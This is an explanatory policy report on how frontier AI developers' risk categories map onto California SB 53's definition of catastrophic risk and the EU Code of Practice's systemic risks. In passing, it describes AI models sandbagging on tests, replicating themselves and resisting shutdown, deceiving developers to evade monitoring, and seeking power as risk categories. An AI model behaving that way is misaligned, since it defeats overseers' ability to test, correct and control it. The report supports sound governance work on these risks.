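# How AI developers' risk categories map onto California's catastrophic-risk definition and the EU's systemic-risk list

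## The two laws and the risk categories companies already used

AI companies and governments use different categories for the large-scale harms that the most capable AI models might cause. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set out their categories first, in safety policies they adopted voluntarily from 2023 onwards. In 2025, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which some company documents call the TFAIA. The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice the same year. The Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter ("the Code") offers developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties on systemic risk. A developer active in both places now has to relate its own categories to California's definition of "catastrophic risk" and the EU's list of "systemic risks".

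### Frontier models and capability thresholds

Both laws concern frontier models, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, describes as the largest and most powerful AI systems. Both identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but before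 training starts, developers can estimate it much more easily than they can predict what the model will be able to do.

Company policies deal with abilities directly, through capability thresholds. A capability threshold, as METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) uses the term, is a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk unless its developer added new protections. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and nine of them used capability thresholds.

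OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the method leads from a feared harm to a release decision. The company first looks for a causal path by which a model could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It then describes the ability a model would need to cause harm in that way. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. Before each release, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance, and it can order slower studies, such as laboratory work with outside experts, when the results are unclear. A group of company leaders judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, OpenAI must put safeguards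 in place before deployment. A second threshold, "Critical", requires safeguards even during development.

Companies sort risks by capability because they have to decide about a model before anyone outside the company has used it. At that stage there is no harm to count, but tests can measure what the model is able to do. Whether a capability ever leads to deaths depends on who gets access, which safeguards hold and a good deal of luck.

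A legislature, by contrast, has to fix in advance which dangers are grave enough to justify a legal duty, across companies whose models and tests differ and change every few months. A number of deaths or a sum of money means the same thing for all of them. SB 53 therefore defines catastrophic risk by outcome: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model engages in one of three listed kinds of conduct. The act sets no capability thresholds. It requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so the companies have to work out which capabilities could lead to those outcomes.

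The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Some of the conduct listed in SB 53, such as expert-level help with weapons, looks like a capability. Meta's policy starts with catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could produce them. The Code falls between the two approaches. It names four risks without giving a casualty number for any of them, then requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

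### What SB 53 and the Code require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a predecessor, SB 1047, the year before. The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its lighter duties apply to every developer that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. The heavier ones apply to "large" developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies in scope at roughly five to eight, including Meta. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk on its website, follow it, and review it at least once a year. With each new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments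 of risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each breach, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover.

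The Code became final on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits each signatory to write a safety and security framework and give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to it. Before placing a model on the EU market, the signatory assesses the model's systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable and reports its reasoning to the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so much of this stays out of public view. METR's comparison of the laws, updated in July 2026, gives reporting deadlines that range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The AI Office can exempt a model above the 10²⁵ line or include one below it. That discretion may become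 very important. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties, but in a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the line within a few years.

The AI Act's duties for these models applied from 2 August 2025. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office began supervising general-purpose models, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. The office can request information, access models and recall them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

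Signing the Code is optional, but the duties behind it are mandatory. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI as signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta declined to sign, so Meta has to satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

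New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027, target the same risks as California's SB 53, according to METR. A company that fits its risk categories to California's definition has therefore done most of the work of fitting them to the other two states' laws.

### Company categories in late 2025

The following table covers five policies as they stood in late 2025, before SB 53 took effect. None was written in response to the act, and they serve here as a historical baseline. Several companies have since written separate compliance frameworks, which they designate as meeting their legal duties. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared the five policies with the Code, and METR's survey covers the same versions. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

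| Company and voluntary framework | Main categories | Risks under study | Manipulation or persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI research and development | Cyber operations | Left out as not well enough understood |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication and adaptation; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological | Dropped in this version |
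| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and development | Misalignment | A main category |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | None listed | Not a category |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | None listed | Not a category |

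Sandbagging means that a model deliberately or habitually underperforms on tests, which would make it look safer than it is. Autonomous replication means that a model can copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Google DeepMind described its work on this last category as exploratory.

The second and third columns differ in what companies commit to do about the risks. OpenAI's main categories, called Tracked Categories, have thresholds with safeguards attached. Its Research Categories mostly commit the company to further study, because the threats are not yet specified well enough to measure or because the ability is dangerous mainly in combination with another. Anthropic's cyber work is harder to sort. METR lists cyber operations among the threats the policy covers, whereas the Future of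 Life Institute describes them as an emerging category under continuing evaluation. The Institute's description is more informative here because it separates risks that a company watches from risks that trigger a fixed response.

Weapons and cyberattacks appear in some form in all five rows, and they have reasonably clear counterparts in both SB 53 and the Code. The companies agreed less on other risks. Three of the five had a main category for AI that speeds up AI research, and one had a main category for manipulation.

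### Two categories without a counterpart

OpenAI's category of AI self-improvement is an example of a company tracking something that a law does not name. A model reaches the High threshold when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model can reach the Critical threshold by producing a generational advance, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

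A model that crosses the Critical threshold does not by that fact alone meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers incidents where a model helps someone make a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evades control. Faster research counts only if it contributes to a foreseeable risk of such an incident later. This gap exists because OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a condition that makes other disasters more likely, since new capabilities might arrive faster than the company's oversight can cope with. SB 53 defines risk by the disaster itself, which must arise from a single incident.

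The Code comes closer, since it lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of systemic risk and self-improvement as one way people might lose control of a model. Because the Code treats AI research as a cause within the loss-of-control category, a signatory could satisfy it without giving AI research a category of its own.

Harmful manipulation is the reverse case. The Code makes it one of the four specified systemic risks, which every signatory must assess for every model within the chapter's scope. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code after leaving persuasion out of their own frameworks. OpenAI had removed it in April 2025, less than three months before the Code appeared, arguing that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It moved the subject to its usage rules and misuse investigations. Anthropic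 said it left persuasion out because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood".

Of the twelve policies in METR's survey, seven belonged to companies that signed the chapter (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). Of these, only Google's listed manipulation among the threats it covered. NVIDIA's policy also covered it, but NVIDIA is not on the Commission's list of signatories. For the other six signatories, the Code added a category they had passed over or rejected when selecting risks. The Code also required measurable capability tiers for manipulation, which are hard to define for a risk that Anthropic had set aside because it was not well enough understood. SB 53 required neither, because manipulation is not among the conduct it lists.

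## How California defines catastrophic risk

Almost every duty in SB 53, including a ban on misleading safety statements, depends on the act's definition of "catastrophic risk". The act therefore does not require developers to assess dangers outside that definition.

The definition is in section 22757.11(c) of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. A risk is catastrophic only if it meets all five of these conditions:

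1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. What the developer does with a frontier model, whether "development, storage, use, or deployment", would "materially contribute" to harm.
3. The harm is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
4. The harm arises from "a single incident".
5. In that incident the model does at least one of three things, the listed conduct. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

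### What the conditions mean

The act defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". In ordinary legal usage a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable developer could anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to affect a decision. The definition concerns risk, so it applies before anyone suffers harm. The developer is the first to judge whether a risk qualifies. A developer that wrongly tells the public its model poses no catastrophic risk has not broken the act's ban on misleading statements if it spoke in good faith and its view was reasonable at the time.

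The second condition covers the development, storage, use and deployment of a model. To "deploy" a model means to give a third party access to use, modify, copy or combine it with other software, except where the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Including development, storage and use extends the definition to models that nobody outside the company has been given access to. The company's own staff might misuse such a model, or a thief might copy it from a server. The model does not have to be the main cause of the harm. Even if a terrorist does the killing, the risk counts if the developer's activity contributed materially. The act gives no percentage or test for what counts as material.

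On the most natural reading, the threshold of "more than 50 people" counts the dead and the seriously injured together, so an incident with 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries qualifies. Property damage is counted separately, so an incident that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold.

The act doesn't define "serious injury" either. Elsewhere, its 24-hour reporting rule refers to "serious physical injury", and its list of reportable incidents refers to "bodily injury". A lawyer could argue that the Legislature left "physical" out of the catastrophic-risk definition on purpose, so that severe psychological injury counts, but the omission could just as well be loose drafting. The act defines property as tangible or intangible, which includes data and money in a bank account as well as buildings. The definition of catastrophic risk does not require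 the people or the property to be in California.

### Harm and conduct must occur together

A risk meets the definition only if the harm is large enough, such as 51 victims, and the model's conduct is on the definition's list, such as giving expert help with a weapon. The many "or"s in the definition make it easy to miss that both are required. If a model gives a group expert help with a nerve agent, but the foreseeable attack would injure 20 people at most, the conduct is listed but the harm is too small. If a hospital's dosing software runs on a frontier model and its errors kill 80 patients, the harm is large enough, but giving wrong doses is not listed conduct.

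The phrase about a single incident comes directly after the words on property, so someone could argue that it limits only the $1 billion and that the 50 deaths carry no conduct requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied the phrase to both in its September 2025 analysis of the final bill, which lists the two amounts of harm and then explains that "such harm must arise from a single incident" in which the model does one of the three things. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, also applies it to both, and METR connects the harm to the conduct with the word "via".

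Shorter summaries often omit the conduct that the act ties to the harm. The synopsis at the start of the committee's analysis describes catastrophic risks as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which leaves out serious injuries as well as the conduct. Anthropic's letter supporting the bill, reprinted in the same document, describes risks of a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages, also without the conduct. A reader relying on these summaries would think the act covers far more kinds of disaster than it does.

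### What the act excludes

A risk that meets all five conditions is still excluded if it comes from information that the public can already find, "in a substantially similar form", from a source other than a foundation model. In explaining the bill, the committee contrasted a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine that information and guide the user through making a new pathogen. The exclusion covers a model that repeats a textbook passage, but probably not one that turns scattered papers into a working procedure, because nobody could find the procedure in similar form elsewhere. Another foundation model does not count as a source, so a developer cannot claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

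The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include authorised military use. This exclusion does not cover state agencies or foreign governments. Separately, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution, though by the developer's activity rather than by the model itself. A developer whose model only formatted a dangerous program's output could use the exclusion to make clear that it is not responsible.

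Under section 22757.16, a loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. Without this rule, a modest cyberattack on a large listed company could pass the $1 billion threshold just by lowering its share price, because shares are intangible property. Stolen shares would presumably still count, since their owner loses the shares themselves. The act does not address falls in the price of bonds or cryptocurrencies, so it is unclear whether these could be "damage" to property.

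### Two invented cases

Suppose that ten unconnected groups each get expert-level help from the same model in making a chemical weapon. Each group carries out one attack, which kills 40 people and seriously injures nobody else. Together the attacks kill 400 people, eight times the number in the act. But no attack kills more than 50, and the single-incident condition prevents anyone from adding them up. The risk of ten such attacks is not a catastrophic risk. (The assumption about injuries is doing a lot of work. A real attack that killed 40 people would probably injure another eleven seriously, and would then cross the line by itself.)

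The answer would be less certain if all ten attacks followed from one conversation with the model. The act does not define "incident", but it refers to one "involving" a model that gives expert-level help. California's Attorney General could therefore argue that the conversation was the incident and that all 400 deaths arose from it. This argument is weakened by the Legislature's removal, during drafting, of wording that would have covered a series of connected events. However, the act also requires courts to construe it liberally, which would help the Attorney General.

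A developer that knows its model has helped kill 40 people in each of ten attacks could hardly argue that an attack killing 51 is unforeseeable. It would probably have to treat the risk of that larger attack as catastrophic, even though the ten attacks do not themselves meet the definition.

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model, acting with no human supervision, will attack a chemical plant's control system and cause a leak that seriously injures 60 workers but kills none. This risk qualifies because the words "or serious injury to" give a serious injury the same weight as a death. Someone relying on the committee's synopsis, which refers to 50 deaths, would conclude that it doesn't qualify.

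The duty to report incidents also covers some events that fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which includes any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, so the leak with 60 injuries would qualify. The ten attacks would not qualify on that ground. They would qualify if they resulted from loss of control of the model or from unauthorised access to its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it works, because one death or bodily injury is then enough. A developer must also report an incident with no victims if a model deceives the developer to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

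### How the Legislature arrived at the definition

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had defined a similar category, "critical harms", the year before in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The final version of SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number, set the monetary threshold at $500 million, and included a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. That definition also had greater legal consequences. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Latham & Watkins note that it would have required them to take steps against misuse by others. SB 53 has no such prohibition, so a developer may release a model that poses a catastrophic risk if it makes the required disclosures and follows its own framework.

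SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk changed considerably during the summer of 2025. The comparison below uses the final act and the bill's July text, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out in an analysis for its 16 July hearing.

| Element | Text of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
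| Monetary threshold | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, not counting equity value |
| Events that count together | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Role of the model | The events involve a "dangerous capability", which has its own definition | The model does one of three listed things |
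| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Conducting one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Exclusions | None | Public information, lawful federal activity, no material contribution |

The change from 100 people to 50 is the only one in the table that clearly widened the definition. The committee proposed it in July as part of a set of amendments. It explained the other main points at length, but its analysis gives no reason for the new number.

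Most of the narrowing came later, and much of it matches what industry had requested. In a letter that the committee reprinted in July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected that "single incident" and "scheme, or course of conduct" contradicted each other and vastly expanded the bill. They asked for unified terms because "catastrophic risk", "dangerous capability" and "critical safety incident" overlapped. They also wanted to exclude publicly available data, non-material contributions and what the letter calls "federation operation", presumably the operations of the federal government. The enacted text makes all of these changes. The groups had also asked to leave out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, but those remain in some form. The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns".

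Merging "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" shifted the definition from what a model is able to do, which is close to how companies write their own policies, to what a model does in an incident. The July amendments would also have made it a critical safety incident for a model to reach one of its developer's thresholds for a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk for the first time, and the developer would have had to report it to the state within 15 days. The final act does not include that trigger.

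### Arguments over a narrow, numerical definition

The committee defended a narrow definition in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a new technology adds to existing ones. It took the idea from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert panel that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The panel advised policymakers to ask whether these models create risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. On this view, the list of conduct covers cases where a model contributes something that once required an expert, and the high threshold restricts the act to what the committee called "the most dire situations". A fixed threshold also makes it harder for a future Attorney General to stretch the act to cover ordinary product failures.

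Industry groups thought the July version was still too broad. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, called it vague and without "clear and objective thresholds". Part of the association's letter seems to be about a different bill. In it, the association objects to a "materially likely" standard and a $100 million threshold for computing costs, neither of which was in the July text, and does not mention the two numerical thresholds that were. Its complaint about models "evading" control is stronger, because the final act does not define evasion. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that criminals can already cause deaths and huge losses with ransomware and ordinary computers, so a large number of victims does not show that AI added anything. The exclusion for public information addresses this objection for advice that a model gives, but not for attacks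 that a model carries out.

The numerical thresholds are of limited use because no test before release can establish whether an attack would kill 45 people or 55. In practice, a developer will ask whether mass casualties are plausible at all, and the threshold of 50 people will mainly exclude small harms, such as individual thefts. The single-incident condition probably excludes more, because it rules out harm spread across many small incidents, however large the total.

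The figures of 50 people and $1 billion will also be slow to change. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its review does not cover "catastrophic risk", so the Legislature will have to recognize without the review's help if either figure proves wrong. This omission fits poorly with Newsom's veto message on SB 1047, in which he insisted that any framework for regulating AI keep pace with the technology.

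Outsiders will also find it hard to check how a developer applies the definition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that compliance "will have to be enforced through media reports, whistleblower tips", and the suspicions of the Attorney General. This criticism of the act's enforcement applies especially to the words "foreseeable and material". A developer that decides a risk is neither can leave it out of its assessments, and few people outside the company would know enough to object.

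The act's whistleblower protections, in the Labor Code, use a slightly wider definition. It repeats the five conditions but covers any "foundation model", where the main definition requires a "frontier model". An employee of a frontier developer who works on these risks can therefore also report a danger from one of the developer's smaller models.

For a definition of this kind, the objections to the undefined words seem to me stronger than the objections to the numbers.

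### New York and Illinois

New York enacted the RAISE Act in 2025, then repealed its text and replaced it with text modelled on California's law. The replacement bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's five conditions almost word for word in section 1420(3), including the figures of fifty people and one billion dollars. It repeats the three listed kinds of conduct and the exclusions, and section 1423 contains the rule on equity. That section also appears in the consolidated statute, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

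Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the same five conditions, three kinds of conduct and exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and non-material contributions. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the enacted law's definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states.

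The differences between the three states' laws lie outside the definition itself. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Both newer laws require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. They also provide for broader reviews than California's. The New York office that administers the RAISE Act must report every year from 2028, and its Illinois counterpart from 2029, and each report must include any recommended updates to the whole act. Either state could therefore receive official advice to change the figure of 50 people or the single-incident condition before California does.

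The shared wording also includes terms that California left undefined, such as "serious injury" and "single incident", which courts in each state will interpret for themselves.

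## How the EU defines systemic risk and its four named risks

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models because of "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines without any number of deaths or sum of money. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the Act's definitions, gives three elements:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
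2. It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which means that harm can spread through the companies and products that build on a model.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, but sets no threshold for either. It also leaves "significant" and "at scale" undefined. Unlike California's definition, it does not require the harm to come from a single incident, so harm that builds up over thousands of separate events can count.

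The requirement that a systemic risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities narrows the EU definition most. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a risk that much weaker models also pose is not systemic, however serious it is. The EU definition therefore compares a model with less capable AI, whereas California's exclusion for public information compares it with sources other than AI.

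Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks from the model's development, release and use, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

The article names no specific risks. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage, gives examples ranging from major accidents to discriminatory content, but its list is explicitly open-ended. A developer relying only on the Act would have to address systemic risks while being very uncertain about which ones. The Code resolves part of that uncertainty for its signatories.

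### The open search and the fixed list

Measure 2.1 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, has signatories identify systemic risks both through an open search and from a fixed list.

In the open search, the signatory lists the risks its model could pose within the five types in Appendix 1.1, which are the five areas of harm in Article 3(65). It must draw on the appendix's examples, which include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, harm to animals and the concentration of power. It must also consider past incidents, near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel.

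Next, the signatory examines the nature of each candidate risk under Appendix 1.2. The appendix lists three "essential" characteristics, which restate the Act's definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the value chain. Six other characteristics contribute to the assessment but are not essential, including speed, irreversibility and the possibility that a few people could cause disproportionate harm. A fast, irreversible risk could therefore still not qualify as systemic if weaker models also pose it. The signatory keeps only the candidates it judges to be systemic.

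Appendix 1.4 contains a fixed list of four specified systemic risks. The signatory must treat all four as identified for every model in scope, even if it considers one of them implausible.

### Where systemic risks come from

Signatories also consider the possible sources of each risk, which Appendix 1.3 groups under three headings. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding software vulnerabilities or planning over long periods. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceiving users, making up facts or resisting changes to its goals. Affordances are what its configuration and surroundings allow, such as the tools it can use, and they share a heading with other circumstances, including the number of users and how easily somebody could remove the safeguards.

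These sources matter mostly in combination. A model that can break into computer networks poses little danger while it runs on an isolated machine and refuses requests to do so. It becomes more dangerous if its developer connects it to the internet, and more dangerous still if it tends to finish its tasks by any available means. The voluntary frameworks of 2025 sorted risks mainly by capability, so a signatory that follows the appendix has to consider more than its own framework required.

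The list of capabilities includes "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights", which is an odd fit because it describes a harm rather than an ability. This gives a tester little idea of what to test.

### The four specified risks

The table condenses the definitions in Appendix 1.4.

| Specified systemic risk | Core of the definition | What it includes |
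|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Making it much easier for malicious actors to develop, obtain or use weapons and materials, or making the effects much worse |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably | Possible causes such as misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and AI that creates or improves AI by itself |
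| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure | Making attacks much easier or more damaging, for example by automating the discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Much stronger persuasion, deception and personal targeting, particularly over many turns of conversation and where people cannot detect it |

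The nearest these definitions come to a severity threshold is wording such as "large-scale" and "significantly".

### How signatories decide what is acceptable

The Code uses a decision procedure, set out in Commitment 4, instead of the fixed amounts of harm in California's law. Before applying it, signatories write scenarios for each identified risk, test the model, and estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros.

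The signatory then applies the criteria described and justified in its safety framework. For the four specified risks, Measure 4.1 requires these criteria to include measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. For a risk found through the open search, the signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The framework must also outline the safeguards required at each tier and estimate when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

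The signatory must leave a safety margin because tests can miss some of a model's capabilities, models can become more capable after the assessment, and users can find ways around the safeguards. If the signatory concludes that any one risk, or the overall risk, is unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment from the identification stage.

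In this respect the Code is stricter than SB 53, which does not itself prohibit the release of a dangerous model. The weakness is that signatories set their own tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable. They have to justify these choices to the AI Office, but Measure 4.1 gives them no common scale. Two companies could therefore get identical test results and reach opposite decisions while correctly following their own frameworks.

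The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have given companies less freedom in setting risk tiers. It called for tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, and for at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable. However, it let companies define tiers by expected harm or by harmful scenarios alone. The final text required companies to base tiers on capabilities, which brought the Code closer to the method that companies such as OpenAI already used.

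### A harm too small for California

Suppose a new model can work out who wrote an anonymous post by matching its style and details against the rest of the web. Somebody builds a search tool on the model, runs it on years of posts from patient forums, and publishes the names and diagnoses of 300,000 Europeans. Nobody dies or is seriously injured, but blackmailers take about $40 million from the victims.

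These losses are far below California's thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion. In the EU, the signatory's open search should find the risk before release, because privacy is an example under fundamental rights. If only the most advanced models can identify authors reliably, the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. It can also spread through the value chain, since other products built on the model could do the same.

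The last requirement is a significant impact on the EU market. Under the definition, that impact can come through negative effects on fundamental rights. Exposing 300,000 people's medical histories seems to be that kind of effect, even if patient forums are a tiny part of the market, as a company might argue.

If older models that anyone can download for free could do the same thing equally well, the patients would suffer just as much, but the risk would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. The signatory would then have a good argument for dropping it from the list. The signatory might still have to report the event afterwards, because Article 3(49) counts a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights as a serious incident, regardless of how advanced the model is.

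### How six mandatory risks became four

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code in several rounds. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) had six mandatory risks. Four were versions of today's four specified risks, and the other two were large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. The list reached its present length in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025). The table tracks the risks whose status changed.

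| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Example in the open search |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory, as its own category | Mandatory, within loss of human oversight | Mandatory, within loss of control | Mandatory, within loss of control |
| Disinformation | Mandatory, within manipulation | Not named | Optional, as "false" content | Example in the open search |
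| Privacy | Optional | Signatories must consider it | Optional | Example in the open search |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Signatories must consider them | Optional | Examples in the open search |

Discrimination is the only risk that had its own mandatory category in two drafts and then lost mandatory status altogether. The drafters explained in the third draft that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that they thought other laws dealt better with some serious risks. They pointed to the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

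Once the drafters required a link to advanced capabilities, discrimination was the hardest of the five remaining risks to keep, because a weak model can be just as biased as a strong one. The second draft had attributed discrimination to "model propensities", while it tied manipulation to high-impact capabilities.

Companies' existing practices also influenced the list. In choosing risks for the second draft, the drafters considered, among other things, whether model developers could meaningfully assess a risk and whether anyone had shown that aspects of it could be tested. Weapons and cyberattacks, which the companies had been testing for, did well on both. CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025) is a joint letter from sixteen organisations and individuals, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. It quotes another of the drafters'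 reasons, which was to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". The letter says that all but one of the company frameworks the drafters cited made no serious attempt to cover human rights or child sexual abuse material. Rules modelled on those frameworks would probably have the same gaps.

The critics also disputed the drafters' reading of the Act. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the drafters added a second test, requiring each risk to stem from a model's advanced capabilities even after the model has qualified as posing systemic risk. Recital 110 states that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and it names bias and discrimination. The joint letter adds that legislators who had negotiated the Act also objected, in a letter published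 on 25 March 2025.

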